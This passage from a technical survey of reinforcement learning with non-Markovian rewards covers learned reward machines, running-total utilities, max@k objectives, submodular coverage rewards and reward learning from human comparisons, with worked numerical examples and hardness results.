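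In *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, Shao (2025) considers the existing methods with optimality guarantees impractical because they need so many samples and it is unclear how to set their parameters. Shao's algorithm is provably optimal and needs fewer samples than earlier ones. However, Yang, Littman and Carbin's theorem implies that no algorithm can have a sample bound that holds in every environment.

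### Learning an unknown machine

An agent that is not given the machine must infer it from the rewards it receives, which can be hard even when the machine is small. For H = 20, the hidden-string reward from the previous section needs only 22 machine states, one for each number of bits matched so far (0 to 20) and one for failure. Finding the string still takes a number of trials exponential in H. Any useful guarantee must therefore assume extra information or set no time limit.

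In *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards*, Gaon and Brafman (2020) drop the time limit. Their agent knows neither the dynamics nor the reward. They assume that rewards are deterministic, that an automaton can recognise the rewarded histories, and that the agent can distinguish different kinds of reward. The agent records which histories earned a reward, fits an automaton to them, pairs its own state with the automaton's, and continues learning on these pairs.

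Gaon and Brafman tried two ways of fitting the automaton. Dana Angluin's L* algorithm uses queries about whether particular histories earn a reward and whether the current automaton is correct. EDSM starts with a tree of all recorded histories and merges branches that seem to behave alike. Gaon and Brafman prove that the agent with L* converges to an optimal policy with probability 1, provided the underlying learning algorithm would converge on an ordinary MDP and the agent keeps trying every action, but the proof gives no rate of convergence. To answer a query about a history, the agent has to produce that history, and random transitions can prevent it from doing so. If each move succeeds with probability 60%, following a planned path of 10 moves takes about 165 attempts on average, and a path of 20 moves takes about 27,000.

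Their experiments show the same difficulty. In problems with a single state, the agent can produce any history at will, and L* did much better than EDSM. One such problem rewarded the agent for choosing arm 1 four times and then arm 3. They also tested a robot on a 5 × 5 grid, where its moves succeeded 60% of the time. When the robot was rewarded for picking up fruit after cleaning all the stains, EDSM combined with the learning algorithm R-max came close to the best policy after about 8 million steps, compared with 2 million for a robot that had the correct automaton from the start. L* made no significant progress. When the reward was for picking up fruit right after two moves to the right, L* found the best policy after about 10 million steps, while EDSM got stuck on a worse one.

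*Online Learning of Non-Markovian Reward Models* (Rens, Raskin and colleagues, 2020) makes L*'s queries easier to answer by assuming that the agent knows the dynamics, can detect the relevant events, and can return to the start at any time. For each query, the agent computes the strategy that will produce the required sequence of events in the fewest expected steps. A human expert also gives the agent a target average reward that should be achievable. If the best policy under the current machine has an expected average reward below the target, the machine must be wrong, and the agent acts at random until it finds a contradiction. If the target is achievable, the agent will, with probability 1, eventually find a machine whose best policy has an expected average reward at least that high. Following that policy then either achieves the expected average or exposes another mistake in the machine.

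The agent learned a correct machine in all three of their test problems. It needed 835 questions on average in a treasure hunt, and 6,060 in an office with requests for mail and doughnuts. It clearly outperformed a deep neural network, but the comparison is not very demanding, because the network's input included how often each past event had occurred but not the order of events. Rens and colleagues describe the network as a reasonable baseline, not an excellent solution.

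All the machines in that work read events defined in advance. Hyde and Santos (2024), in *Detecting Hidden Triggers*, drop this requirement. Their algorithm looks for conflicts, in which the same action leads from the same state to the same next state but earns different rewards, so something earlier in the history must explain the difference. An optimisation program assigns a machine state to every recorded step so that all conflicts disappear, using as few machine states as possible. The transitions that change the machine state are the hidden triggers. The machine is guaranteed to reproduce every reward only on the recorded trajectories. If a new trajectory contradicts it, the agent solves the program again.

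The agent learned to act optimally every time on four office tasks, but the total solving time needed to find a machine ranged from about 0.1 seconds for coffee delivery to about 12,000 seconds for a patrol of four rooms. For a task that required both coffee and mail, in either order, the machines had 3.2 states on average instead of the expected four, because the agent sometimes settled on one order and never discovered the other.

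Hyde and Santos also found that the timing of the rewards matters. A task about cooking and eating breakfast took 4.4 seconds to solve when the agent received rewards along the way, and 1,103 seconds when it received only the total at the end. A harder version that included washing up took 154 seconds with rewards along the way, but without them there was no stable solution after 100,000 seconds. Moving all the reward to the end makes no real difference to a planner that knows the reward function, but an agent that has to discover the machine can use intermediate rewards to learn what matters.

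A guarantee with a time limit becomes possible if the agent can see the machine's state. Trapasso, Iocchi and Patrizi (2025) assume this in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning in Discrete-Action Non-Markovian Reward Decision Processes* for their algorithm QR-Max, which starts without knowing the dynamics or the machine's rules. In the hidden-string example, this assumption would let the agent see at once when it chose a wrong bit, so every failed episode would reveal at least one more correct bit, and the agent would succeed within 21 episodes.

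QR-Max builds on R-max, which assumes that any action it has not tried often enough leads to the highest possible reward, and so explores until it has tried everything worth trying. Applied directly to pairs of cell and machine state, R-max relearns the dynamics for every machine state, although a robot moves in the same way with or without coffee. QR-Max learns them only once. Suppose learning the dynamics takes 39 samples of each action in each cell, the number Trapasso and colleagues used in their experiments. For the 10 errands in any order, R-max would need 25 × 1,024 × 4 × 39, or about 4 million samples. QR-Max would need 25 × 4 × 39 = 3,900 for the dynamics and one for each of the 25,600 pairs, a total of 29,500. Trapasso and colleagues prove that, with high probability, QR-Max acts noticeably worse than optimally in only a polynomial number of steps.

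They compared the algorithms on grids with tasks such as collecting a letter and a coffee and delivering both. The table gives the average number of steps until the policy was statistically indistinguishable from the optimal one:

| Grid | R-max on the pairs | QR-Max | QR-Max with the machine given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 | 49,759 | 14,483 | 4,150 |
| 12 × 9 | 272,080 | 24,222 | 3,125 |
| 15 × 15 | 82,000 | 20,150 | 5,630 |

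QR-Max was about 3 to 11 times faster than R-max, and 12 to 87 times faster when it was also given the reward machine. Trapasso and colleagues summarize the improvement as one to two orders of magnitude, which fits the version with the reward machine better. QR-Max had its largest advantage over Toro Icarte and colleagues' Q-learning method from 2018, which does not model the dynamics. On the 15 × 15 grid, a nearby coffee machine led to a reward of 1 and a more distant one to a reward of 1,000. The Q-learning method kept going to the nearby coffee machine and needed 9.9 million steps to find the best policy, although it had the reward machine from the start.

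## Rewards that depend on running totals

A reward can depend on the past through a single number, such as the total earned so far. The planner can add that number to the state, just as it would add a reward machine's state. The difficulty of planning then depends on how many values the number can take and whether nearby values can share a table entry.

### Utilities of the total

Suppose an agent maximises the expected value of u(Σ_h r_h), where the step rewards r_h are Markovian and the utility function u is the square root. It has one step left and can take either a guaranteed 2 or an even chance of 5 or 0. If it has earned nothing so far, the guaranteed 2 is better, with a utility of √2 ≈ 1.41 against an expected √5/2 ≈ 1.12 for the gamble. If it has already earned 4, the gamble is better, with an expected utility of (√9 + √4)/2 = 2.5 against √6 ≈ 2.45 for the guaranteed 2. The state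 and the step are the same in both cases, so the agent has to know its running total to choose the best action.

It needs no other information about the past. Wu and Xu (2023), in *Risk-sensitive Markov Decision Process and Learning under General Utility Functions*, proved that if u is continuous and strictly increasing, the following recursion on the state s and the running total y finds the best history-dependent policy:

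V_{H+1}(s, y) = u(y)

V_h(s, y) = max over a of E[ V_{h+1}(s′, y + r_h) ]

This is the same recursion as on the history tree, except that all histories with the same current state and running total share one entry.

If every reward is a whole number from 0 to 5 and the episode has 20 steps, there are 101 possible totals. With 10 states and 4 actions, planning takes at most 101 × 8,000 = 808,000 operations. If the agent instead earns either 0 or 2^(−h) at each step h, every sequence of rewards has a different total. The number of possible totals doubles at each step and passes a million by step 20, so storing the total saves no memory over storing the whole sequence of rewards.

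Rounding the totals solves this problem if u is not too steep. Suppose step rewards lie between 0 and 1, and changing the total by d changes u by at most L·d. Two agents in the same state whose totals differ by d can follow the same plan and finish with utilities at most L·d apart. Their best achievable values then differ by at most L·d, so the planner can round totals to a grid with spacing w. Wu and Xu's bounds imply that the resulting policy loses at most 2HLw. For H = 20, L = 1 and w = 0.01, the loss is at most 0.4 with 2,001 totals. The guarantee covers √(1 + y), with L = 1/2, but not √y, which is infinitely steep at zero.

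This smoothness holds for optimal policies but not for all policies. In Wu and Xu's counterexample, an agent takes a good action if its running total is rational and a bad one if it is irrational, so arbitrarily close totals can have very different values.

The larger state adds little to the number of samples needed for learning, because the dynamics do not depend on the running total. With a simulator, the number of samples that Wu and Xu's algorithm needs grows only logarithmically as the grid gets finer. It also grows with the seventh power of H, compared with the fourth power in the lower bound they cite for ordinary rewards.

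Rounding gives no such guarantee when the utility jumps, as it does for a traveller who only cares about staying within a budget B. In *The Odds of Staying on Budget*, Haase and Kiefer (2014) proved that deciding whether some policy keeps the total cost within B with at least a given probability is PSPACE-complete for processes that never return to the same state. These include every finite-horizon MDP once the state contains the step number. Adding the running cost to the state still gives an exact algorithm. Its running time is polynomial in the value of B, but the length of the problem's description depends only on the number of digits in B. For example, switching from euros to cents adds two digits to B but multiplies the number of possible totals by 100.

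The running total is also enough memory for optimizing conditional value at risk, as *Regret Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes, although that measure is not the expected value of a trajectory-wise reward.

### Why exponential utilities need no memory

An agent with the utility u(y) = −e^(−βy), where β > 0, is averse to risk but can ignore its running total. If it has earned y and will earn z more, its utility is −e^(−βy) · e^(−βz). The reward already earned multiplies the value of every continuation by the same positive number, e^(−βy), so it cannot change which continuation is best. With β = 0.5 and a running total of 0, the guaranteed 2 has an expected utility of −0.37 and the gamble −0.54. With a running total of 4, these become −0.050 and −0.073, and the guaranteed 2 is still better.

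According to *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria* (Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz, 2023), Howard and Matheson first studied the exponential utility objective in 1972, and it remains the most widely used objective in risk-sensitive planning, mainly because it is mathematically tractable. In a finance example from *Distributional Deep Hedging* (2026), a trading desk with an exponential utility can choose its trades based only on its current position and the market, so an early loss does not change what it does later.

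In *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes*, Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023) studied objectives that vary continuously with the distribution of the total. They proved that backward induction on the original states can exactly optimise only the expected total, exponential utilities, and objectives that rank policies in the same way as one of these. Their proof uses the independence axiom and the condition that adding the same amount to every outcome never reverses a preference. The square root violates the second condition, because adding 4 to both options made the gamble better than the guaranteed 2.

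With discounting, the agent needs to know the step number. In an example from Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz, an agent with an exponential utility and β = 1 repeatedly chooses between two lotteries. The riskier one pays 0 or 4 with equal probability, and the safer one pays 1 with probability 90% and 5 otherwise. Discounting multiplies the payoffs by a quarter at each step. The agent takes the safer lottery first and the riskier one at every later step. This is because an exponential utility is almost linear when the stakes are small, and the riskier lottery has the higher average.

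### The best of several attempts

People who use a language model to write a program or prove a theorem often let it try several times and keep the best result. In *Theoretical Foundations of max@k Reinforcement Learning*, Poiani, Bernasconi and Celli model this as an agent that makes K attempts, each starting from the same state and lasting H steps, and remembers its earlier attempts. The agent receives the highest total reward from any single attempt. The reward at each step is Markovian, but the final reward is not additive because it is the maximum over attempts.

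In one example, the agent has two attempts and chooses one action in each. The safe action gives a reward of 1/2 with probability 1 − γ, where γ = 0.1, and the risky action gives a reward of 1 with probability 1/4. Either action gives 0 if it fails. A Markovian policy can depend on which attempt it is but not on earlier results, and the best one takes each action once. The score is 1 if the risky action succeeds and 1/2 if only the safe one does, so the expected score is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5875.

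An agent that uses the history can take the safe action first and choose its next action based on the result. If the safe action gave a reward, the agent has 1/2 and takes the risky action, for an expected score of 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.625. If it gave no reward, the agent takes the safe action again, for an expected score of 0.45. The overall expected score is 0.9 × 0.625 + 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.6075, or 5/8 − γ/8 − γ²/2 in general. The paper's simplified formula has γ² in place of γ²/2.

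With longer attempts, the agent needs two numbers from the past: the best total M from earlier attempts and the running total G of the current one. The final score is the largest of M, the current attempt's final total and the totals of later attempts. Past rewards affect this score only through M and G, so two histories with the same state, attempt number, step number, M and G have the same best continuation.

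To show that both numbers matter, Poiani and colleagues let each of two attempts begin with a coin flip that pays 0 or 1. The agent then chooses between a guaranteed 1/2 and a risky action that pays 1 with probability 1/4 and otherwise nothing. Suppose it takes the guaranteed 1/2 in the first attempt, which is optimal, so that M is 1/2 or 3/2. Its best choices in the second attempt are:

| Best earlier total M | Running total G = 0 | Running total G = 1 |
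|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | Risky | Guaranteed |
| 3/2 | Either | Risky |

If M = 1/2 and G = 0, the guaranteed 1/2 would only match the earlier result, so the agent loses nothing by gambling. If M = 1/2 and G = 1, the agent can secure a total of 3/2. If M = 3/2 and G = 1, the same total is no improvement, so the agent gambles. The optimal expected score is 42/32. An agent that forgets either M or G can get at most 41/32.

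### Planning with rounded totals

Both M and G can take exponentially many values, so Poiani and colleagues round each step reward to a grid with spacing w and run backward induction on the rounded problem. Rounding changes the total of an attempt by at most Hw. A maximum changes by no more than the largest change in any of its inputs, so the error does not grow with K. The resulting policy loses at most 2Hw, with up to Hw from planning with the rounded rewards and up to Hw from applying the policy to the true ones.

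After rounding, M and G each have about H/w possible values, so planning takes on the order of K·S²·A·H³/w² operations. To keep the loss to at most ε, w must be about ε/H, which gives K·S²·A·H⁵/ε². (The paper omits the factor K when it makes this substitution.) With 10 states, 4 actions, 20 steps, two attempts and w = 0.01, planning takes about 64 billion operations. An ordinary computer can carry these out, but there are 8 million times as many as for a single attempt with an additive reward.

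Rounding works because histories with nearly equal M and G have nearly equal values. The satisfiability reward from the hardness proof lacks this property, since changing one bit can turn a reward of 1 into 0.

### Why exact planning is still hard

The rounding algorithm slows down as the required accuracy increases, and Poiani and colleagues proved that some slowdown is unavoidable unless P = NP. They start from subset-sum, the NP-hard problem of deciding whether some of the whole numbers w_1, …, w_n add up exactly to a target T.

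Two attempts are enough for the reduction. In the first, the agent earned T + 1, so the second improves its score only by the amount above T + 1. The agent now chooses between a sure payment of 1 + η, where η is tiny, and an even chance of 0 or 2. After that it has no more decisions. For each w_i, a fair coin decides whether the agent receives that amount, and a last coin adds T + 3 or nothing. Let X be the sum of all these later payments. There are three cases:

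- If X is less than T, neither option improves the score.
- If X is greater than T, both options improve it, and the sure payment is better by η.
- If X equals T, the sure payment improves the score by only η, while the gamble improves it by 1 half the time.

The gamble's advantage is therefore ½·P(X = T) − η·P(X ≥ T). If no subset adds up to T, then P(X = T) = 0 and the sure payment is better. If some subset does, P(X = T) is at least 2^(−(n+1)), and with η = 2^(−n)/8 the gamble is better. For the numbers 3, 5 and 6, the gamble is better by about 0.020 when T = 8, because 3 + 5 = 8. The gamble is worse by about 0.010 when T = 10, because no subset adds up to 10. A planner that always identified the better action would therefore solve subset-sum.

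The two actions can differ in value by as little as about 2^(−n), which is below 10^(−15) for n = 50. The rounding algorithm would need an exponentially fine grid to distinguish them, so the hardness result does not contradict the algorithm's guarantee. An agent that picks the wrong action when the gap is this small loses almost nothing.

Only one decision remains, so the difficulty lies in computing the value of each option. Poiani and colleagues infer that the exact problem is not in NP, but their proof does not establish this. They expect the problem to be in PSPACE. If it is, proving that it lies outside NP would also prove that NP and PSPACE differ, which is still an open question.

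### How much adaptation can gain

In the example with γ = 0.1, using the history raises the score by only 3%. Poiani and colleagues found a process in which the gain is at least 24% when a parameter K is large. The safe action gives a reward of 1/K with probability 1/K, and the risky one gives 1/2 with probability 1/K². For K = 100, the safe action has a 1% chance of giving 0.01, and the risky one has a 0.01% chance of giving 0.5.

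The agent should play safe until its first success and take risks from then on, because a second safe success would add nothing. A Markovian policy has to fix the number of safe attempts in advance. The best number is about 69 out of 100, which is sometimes too few to get a success and sometimes more than necessary. The expected score is about 0.0081 for the adaptive policy and 0.0065 for the best fixed plan. This is a single constructed process, so a gain of this size may not be typical.

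### Learning takes K times as many samples

Poiani and colleagues prove that an agent that must learn the dynamics from a simulator needs, in the worst case, on the order of K·S·A·H³/ε² samples to come within ε of the best policy, which is K times the number for an ordinary MDP. When the dynamics are the same at every step and ε is small, their algorithm matches this bound up to logarithmic factors.

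The extra factor comes from rare successes. Small differences between actions matter more when there are more attempts. Suppose one action succeeds 1% of the time and another 1.1%. The difference hardly matters on a single attempt, but over 100 attempts the better action raises the chance of at least one success from 63% to 67%. A standard estimate of the number of samples needed to detect a difference Δ in a probability p is p(1 − p)/Δ². Telling 1% from 1.1% takes about 10,000 samples, while telling 63% from 67% directly would take roughly 200.

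### Models judged on several attempts

Developers can train a model to maximize the reward of its best answer out of K instead of its average reward. The score-function gradient allows this because it works with any reward defined on the whole set of answers. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of estimating this gradient for language models and proposes a less noisy one.

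The example with γ = 0.1 shows what different kinds of training could achieve:

| How the agent chooses its two attempts | Expected best score |
|---|---|
| Safe both times, as is best for a single attempt | 0.495 |
| Independently at random, safe with probability 62% | 0.530 |
| One safe and one risky, fixed in advance | 0.5875 |
| Safe first, then according to the result | 0.6075 |

Training for the best of K independent answers can at most move a model from the first row to the second. Reaching the other two rows requires coordinated attempts. Poiani and colleagues see a parallel with systems that write answers in sequence and use earlier ones to improve later ones, and suggest that a short summary of past attempts may be enough.

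That suggestion depends on assumptions that language models do not satisfy. The theory uses a table of states and, for learning, a simulator that can try any action in any state, but a language model's state is all the text so far. If a grader scores only finished answers, G stays at 0 until the end and M is the only extra number. If the grade is also just pass or fail, M is unnecessary too, because nothing matters after a success. An agent that knows the dynamics should then repeat the policy with the best chance of passing on a single attempt.

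In practice, repeating a failed approach is often a mistake, because the problem does not change between attempts. Suppose method A solves 60% of problems, method B solves the other 40%, and the model cannot distinguish the two kinds. In the tabular model, attempts are independent, so using A twice would succeed 84% of the time. On a real problem, A fails again if it failed the first time, so using it twice still solves only 60% of problems, while trying A and then B solves all of them. Choosing the next attempt therefore requires information about which method failed, and neither M nor G includes it.

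## Rewards with diminishing returns

Some rewards depend on more of the past than one or two running totals can record. Suppose a drone surveys a nature reserve, and its reward is the number of different regions it sees. It sees regions 1, 2 and 3 from the hill, regions 3 and 4 from the lake, and regions 1 and 2 from the tower. The lake is worth 2 on its own but adds only 1 after the hill, because the drone has already seen region 3. The tower adds nothing after the hill, and neither does a second visit to the hill.

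Rewards of this kind are submodular. Let F(X) be the reward for visiting the set of states X. The marginal gain of a further state s is F(X ∪ {s}) − F(X), and F is submodular if this gain never increases as the set grows. In symbols, whenever Y contains X but not s,

F(X ∪ {s}) − F(X) ≥ F(Y ∪ {s}) − F(Y)

The guarantees below also assume that F is never negative and that extra visits never lower it. With two rooms and two steps, the number of different rooms an agent visits equals the XOR reward plus 1, so no additive reward can express it.

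Prajapat and colleagues use the example of a drone that should cover the areas of a gorilla sanctuary with the most nests. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Planning with Submodular Objective Functions*, describe a carmaker whose cars can each transmit data from only one sensor at a time, and the value of a reading depends on what the company already knows. Similarly, in experiment design, a measurement close to an earlier one reveals little. De Santi, Prajapat and Krause (2024), in *Global Reinforcement Learning*, give an example with the opposite structure: when building a molecule atom by atom, an atom can be worth more once certain others are in place.

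As with errands that can be done in any order, the memory may have to distinguish every set of visited states, of which there are up to 2^S. The 900 cells of a 30 × 30 grid have about 10^271 subsets. A horizon of 40 steps rules out most of them, but an agent with five actions still has 5^40, or about 10^28, possible action sequences.

### Choosing places and reaching them

The problem would be much easier if the agent could jump to any state at every step. A greedy algorithm, which always picks the state with the largest marginal gain, would then earn at least 63% of the optimum. If the agent has k steps, adding all k states of the best solution at any point would close the remaining gap to the optimum. By submodularity, their separate gains add up to at least that gap, so the greedy choice closes at least 1/k of it. After k steps, the gap is at most (1 − 1/k)^k of the optimum, which is less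 than 1/e, or about 37%.

When the agent has to travel, a greedy choice can lead to a dead end. Suppose the agent would see two new regions in the first cell of the left corridor and none after that, but one new region in each of the right corridor's 20 cells. If it has 20 steps and cannot turn back, the greedy agent goes left and earns 2 instead of 20.

Submodular orienteering is the problem of finding a walk through a graph, within a length limit, that maximises a submodular reward on the nodes it visits. Prajapat and colleagues turn any such problem into a deterministic MDP by making the nodes states, the edges actions and the length limit the horizon. They conclude that planning with submodular rewards is hard even to approximate. If OPT is the best achievable reward, then for any γ > 0, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a reward of OPT / log^(1−γ) OPT, under the standard assumption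 that some problems in NP have no randomised algorithm that is always correct and runs in quasi-polynomial time. Quasi-polynomial time, such as n^(log n), is between polynomial and exponential.

The bound comes from another problem, the group Steiner tree, which asks for the shortest road network that connects a starting town to at least one town in each of k groups. Halperin and Krauthgamer showed in 2003 that, under the same assumption, no polynomial algorithm can always get within a factor of log^(2−γ) k of the shortest length. Chekuri and Pál then showed that a good enough route planner could be used to beat this limit. Suppose the agent earns a reward for each group it visits and has enough steps to tour the shortest network. If the planner always collects at least a quarter of the available reward, its first route visits at least a quarter of the groups, the next visits at least a quarter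 of the rest, and so on, so 25 routes are enough for 1,000 groups. A planner that collects 1/α of the reward needs about α · log k routes, which together form a network roughly α · log k times as long as the shortest. Since this factor cannot beat Halperin and Krauthgamer's limit, α cannot be much smaller than log k.

The theorem rules out every constant approximation factor, but the logarithm of OPT grows slowly, and squaring OPT only doubles it. The satisfiability reward was far harder to plan for, because no fast planner could guarantee even a millionth of the optimum.

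### Crediting actions with later gains

Prajapat and colleagues also propose SubPO, a policy gradient algorithm that credits each action with the marginal gains that follow it. Suppose a drone's four moves add 3, 1, 0 and 2 new regions. The basic policy gradient multiplies all four updates by the total, 6, while SubPO multiplies them by 6, 3, 2 and 2. Leaving out earlier gains makes the gradient estimate less noisy, as it does with step rewards. The formula works for any reward on sets of states, submodular or not.

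SubPO has a constant-factor guarantee if the dynamics barely constrain the agent. Prajapat and colleagues consider processes in which the agent can choose any state as its next one, from anywhere, and reaches it with probability 1 − ε, otherwise landing in a random other state. If the policy depends only on the step number, its expected reward also has diminishing returns in the action probabilities. Any such policy that small changes cannot improve then earns at least half as much as the best one, and a modified version of SubPO reaches 63%.

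For general dynamics, they use the curvature c, which measures how far a state's marginal gain can fall below its value on its own. If a new state always adds at least 60% of F({s}), whatever the agent has visited before, c is at most 0.4. Now consider the additive reward that pays F({s}) at every visit. It is never smaller than F, and F is never smaller than 1 − c times it. Let π be the best policy for the additive reward and π* the best for F. Then

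F-value of π ≥ (1 − c) · additive value of π ≥ (1 − c) · additive value of π* ≥ (1 − c) · F-value of π*

So π earns at least a fraction 1 − c of the optimum, and backward induction can find π. Prajapat and colleagues state this guarantee for SubPO, but they assume in the proof that any policy SubPO cannot improve is also optimal for the additive reward. That assumption can fail, because SubPO may rightly avoid a state that is valuable on its own but overlaps with what the agent has already seen. For plain coverage, other visits can make a state worthless, so c is usually 1, which makes the guarantee zero.

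De Santi and colleagues update the additive reward after each planning step. In a deterministic process, they choose a reward that, plus a constant, equals F on the current trajectory and is at most F on every other. Any trajectory that scores higher than the current one on this reward therefore also scores higher on F, so the planner can solve an ordinary MDP, switch to the better trajectory and repeat. Their guarantees also depend on curvature.

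Prajapat and colleagues compared SubPO with the same kind of policy gradient trained on the additive reward. They used 30 × 30 cells and 40 steps for the grid tasks, and ran item collection and experiment design 20 times in each of 10 random environments. In the gorilla task, the additive agent got stuck in an area with many nests, where it earned the same reward repeatedly, while SubPO kept exploring. A Markovian policy did about as well as a history-dependent one in that task, but slightly worse at collecting items, where it helps to know what the agent already has.

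In a building with two rooms joined by a corridor, the Markovian policy explored mainly one side, while the history-dependent policy learned to explore both. A Markovian policy that uses the step number could also cover both rooms, but training did not find one. SubPO also taught a simulated car to complete a lap with 13 turns and a simulated walking robot to explore its surroundings, while agents trained with additive rewards learned to stay still. These comparisons show that giving full reward for repeated visits is a mistake, but they do not show how close SubPO comes to the best route.

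### A policy that remembers a few landmarks

Wang and colleagues proved that their algorithm earns at least about 0.4/H of the optimum for any monotone submodular reward and any dynamics, where H is the horizon. For 20 steps, that is 2%. The additive plan has a better guarantee, 1/H, since a trajectory is worth at least as much as its most valuable state. But Wang and colleagues' algorithm is optimal for additive rewards and, with a suitable rounding step, reaches about 63% of the optimum when the agent can jump to any state.

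Rohwedder and Zenklusen (2026), in *Strong and Compact Policies for Submodular Markov Decision Processes*, reduced the loss from a factor of order H to one of order log H. They explain that the usual method for submodular problems, which Wang and colleagues also use, can go wrong because it estimates a policy's reward as if visits to different states were independent. Suppose each of 20 corridors has 20 cells and its own colour, and the reward is the number of colours the agent sees. An agent that picks a corridor at random visits each cell with probability 1/20 and sees one colour. If the visits were independent, it would see each colour with probability 1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64, or about 13 colours on average.

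Rohwedder and Zenklusen's linear program represents a trajectory as a numbered sequence of points that alternate between states and actions. For every small set I of possible points, the program has a variable x_I for the probability that the trajectory passes through all of them. The constraints make these probabilities consistent with each other and with the environment's dynamics.

The agent turns the solution into a policy using conditional probabilities. Suppose the program assigns probability 0.4 to passing through u and 0.3 to passing through both u and v. An agent that remembers u then chooses v with probability 0.3/0.4 = 0.75. In general, an agent that remembers the points in I chooses v with probability x_{I∪{v}} / x_I.

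The program covers only small sets, so the agent cannot condition on its whole history and instead consults a few landmarks. In the version with the best guarantee, it finds them by writing its current position as a sum of powers of two, largest first, and taking the running totals. For example, 13 = 8 + 4 + 1, so at point 13 the agent consults points 8, 12 and 13. At point 1,000 it consults only six points: 512, 768, 896, 960, 992 and 1,000. The agent has already reached all of these points, whereas Chekuri and Pál's algorithm for deterministic routes starts by guessing the midpoint, which an agent in a random environment cannot know in advance.

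The program must also account for the reward, which is not linear. The algorithm therefore sets a target T, samples a trajectory from the current solution, and constructs a linear function that is at least as large as F on every trajectory. If the current solution scores below T on this function, the algorithm adds the constraint that the score must be at least T and solves the program again. Any policy that earns T under F satisfies the new constraint, so the search does not exclude it. Once new samples stop producing constraints, the solution very probably gives a policy that earns the guaranteed share of T.

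The general version divides a trajectory of d^r points into d parts, divides each part into d smaller ones, and so on, r times. The policy consults at most r points and earns at least about 1/((d − 1)(r + 1)) of the optimum. For 512 steps, or 1,024 points, the options include:

| Parts per division, d | Most points consulted, r | Guaranteed share of the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 9.1% |
| 4 | 5 | 5.6% |
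| 32 | 2 | 1.1% |

The additive plan guarantees only 0.2% here. The running time is about n^r, where n is the number of possible points. With d = 2, r grows like log H, so the running time is quasi-polynomial. Fixing r at about 1/ε makes the running time polynomial, but the loss grows to order H^ε.

This result is theoretical so far, and Rohwedder and Zenklusen report no experiments. With 10 states, 4 actions and 512 steps there are 25,600 possible points, and even r = 2 requires an unknown for every set of up to three points, nearly 3 trillion in all. They note that many of these unknowns are unnecessary. Under the hardness assumption, the logarithmic loss is close to the best possible even for quasi-polynomial algorithms. It is not known whether a polynomial algorithm can match it, even for deterministic routes.

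The result also shows that an agent may need to remember little. Each decision depends on at most about log H past points, although the table of probabilities is still quasi-polynomial in size. Before this result, nobody knew whether a policy with a short description could have a loss that grows more slowly than H.

### When old visits stop mattering

If the effect of a visit fades, the agent may only need to remember its last few positions. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Submodular Trajectory Rewards* (Zolfimoselo, Geroliminis and Kamgarpour, 2026) studies drones that monitor traffic. When a drone observes a road, the value of observing it again drops to zero, then recovers to a fraction 1 − e^(−βℓ) of its full value after ℓ steps. The ordinary curvature is 1 here, because a drone adds nothing if others are already watching the same roads.

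The pre-window curvature c_m is the largest share of a marginal gain that visits more than m steps ago can remove. For the traffic reward, c_m = e^(−β(m+1)), so with β = 0.4 it is 0.67 for m = 0 and 0.20 for m = 3. A single drone can run backward induction on its current position and its last m positions, ignoring older visits, and earn at least 1 − c_m of the optimum. For β = 0.4, this is at least 33% with no past positions and 80% with three.

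Drones in a team plan one after another, and each maximises the reward it adds to the total of the drones before it. If they move independently, the team earns at least (1 − c_m)/(2 − c_m) of the optimum, apart from a sampling error. With m = 3 this is 44%, even if the drones in the optimal team know each other's full histories. Planning in sequence limits the guarantee to one half even when c_m = 0, but for a fixed m its computing time does not grow exponentially with the number of drones.

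Zolfimoselo and colleagues compared this planner with SubPO on a 20 × 20 grid over 20 steps, with β = 0.4. The table shows the average reward divided by the total value of all roads, using the better of SubPO's Markovian and history-dependent versions:

| Drones | Sequential planner, m = 3 | SubPO, same time | SubPO, 20 times as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.669 | 0.675 | 0.710 |
| 15 | 1.443 | 1.329 | 1.478 |
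| 30 | 2.445 | 2.178 | 2.321 |

SubPO ran on a GPU, while the sequential planner used a single CPU core. SubPO did better with small teams, especially when it had more time, but with 30 drones it still did worse than the planner, even with 20 times as long.

If roads never regained their value, c_m would be 1 for every m below H, because a visit at the start could still make a later visit worthless. Remembering only recent positions would then guarantee nothing. Rohwedder and Zenklusen's method uses landmarks spread over the whole past, and its guarantee still holds, with a loss that grows only logarithmically with the horizon.

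## Learning a trajectory-wise reward from human comparisons

Most of the planners discussed so far are given the reward. If the reward represents a person's judgement, the agent first has to infer it, for example by asking the person which of two trajectories is better. In the preference model from the first section, the probability of each answer depends only on the difference R(τ_1) − R(τ_0), and R need not be additive. Theorists have used this to extend their guarantees to trajectory-wise rewards, but these guarantees bound only the amount of data the agent needs, not its computation time.

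### Two trajectories per round

*Dueling RL* (Pacchiano, Saha and Lee, 2021) formalizes the problem of learning a non-Markovian reward from human comparisons. In each of T rounds, the agent runs two policies, and a person chooses the better of the two resulting trajectories. A known function maps each trajectory to d numerical features, and the reward is a weighted sum of these features with unknown weights. A feature may depend on the whole trajectory, such as whether two bits in it differ, so the best policy may have to depend on the history.

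The agent's regret is the expected reward it loses by not playing the best policy from the start, averaged over the two policies it runs. For known dynamics, Pacchiano and colleagues proved that regret grows at most on the order of S·H·d·√T, apart from logarithmic factors. Quadrupling the number of rounds therefore doubles the bound on total regret and halves the bound on average regret per round. Because there are enormously many history-dependent policies, they considered only those that are optimal for some choice of weights. This restriction helps because the logarithm of the number of essentially different policies of this kind is polynomial.

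In *Human-in-the-loop*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2022) use no reward function. They assume only that the probability of preferring one trajectory to another belongs to a known class of functions, and that some policy wins at least half of its comparisons against every other policy. Their agent estimates the dynamics and the preferences, discards policies that are very probably not the best, and runs the two remaining policies whose comparison is most uncertain. Its regret also grows like the square root of the number of episodes.

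### Learning from a fixed set of comparisons

Often the comparisons already exist and the agent cannot ask for more. Zhan and colleagues designed the FREEHAND algorithm for this offline setting. Its inputs are a list of compared pairs, a class of candidate rewards and, in the basic version, the true dynamics.

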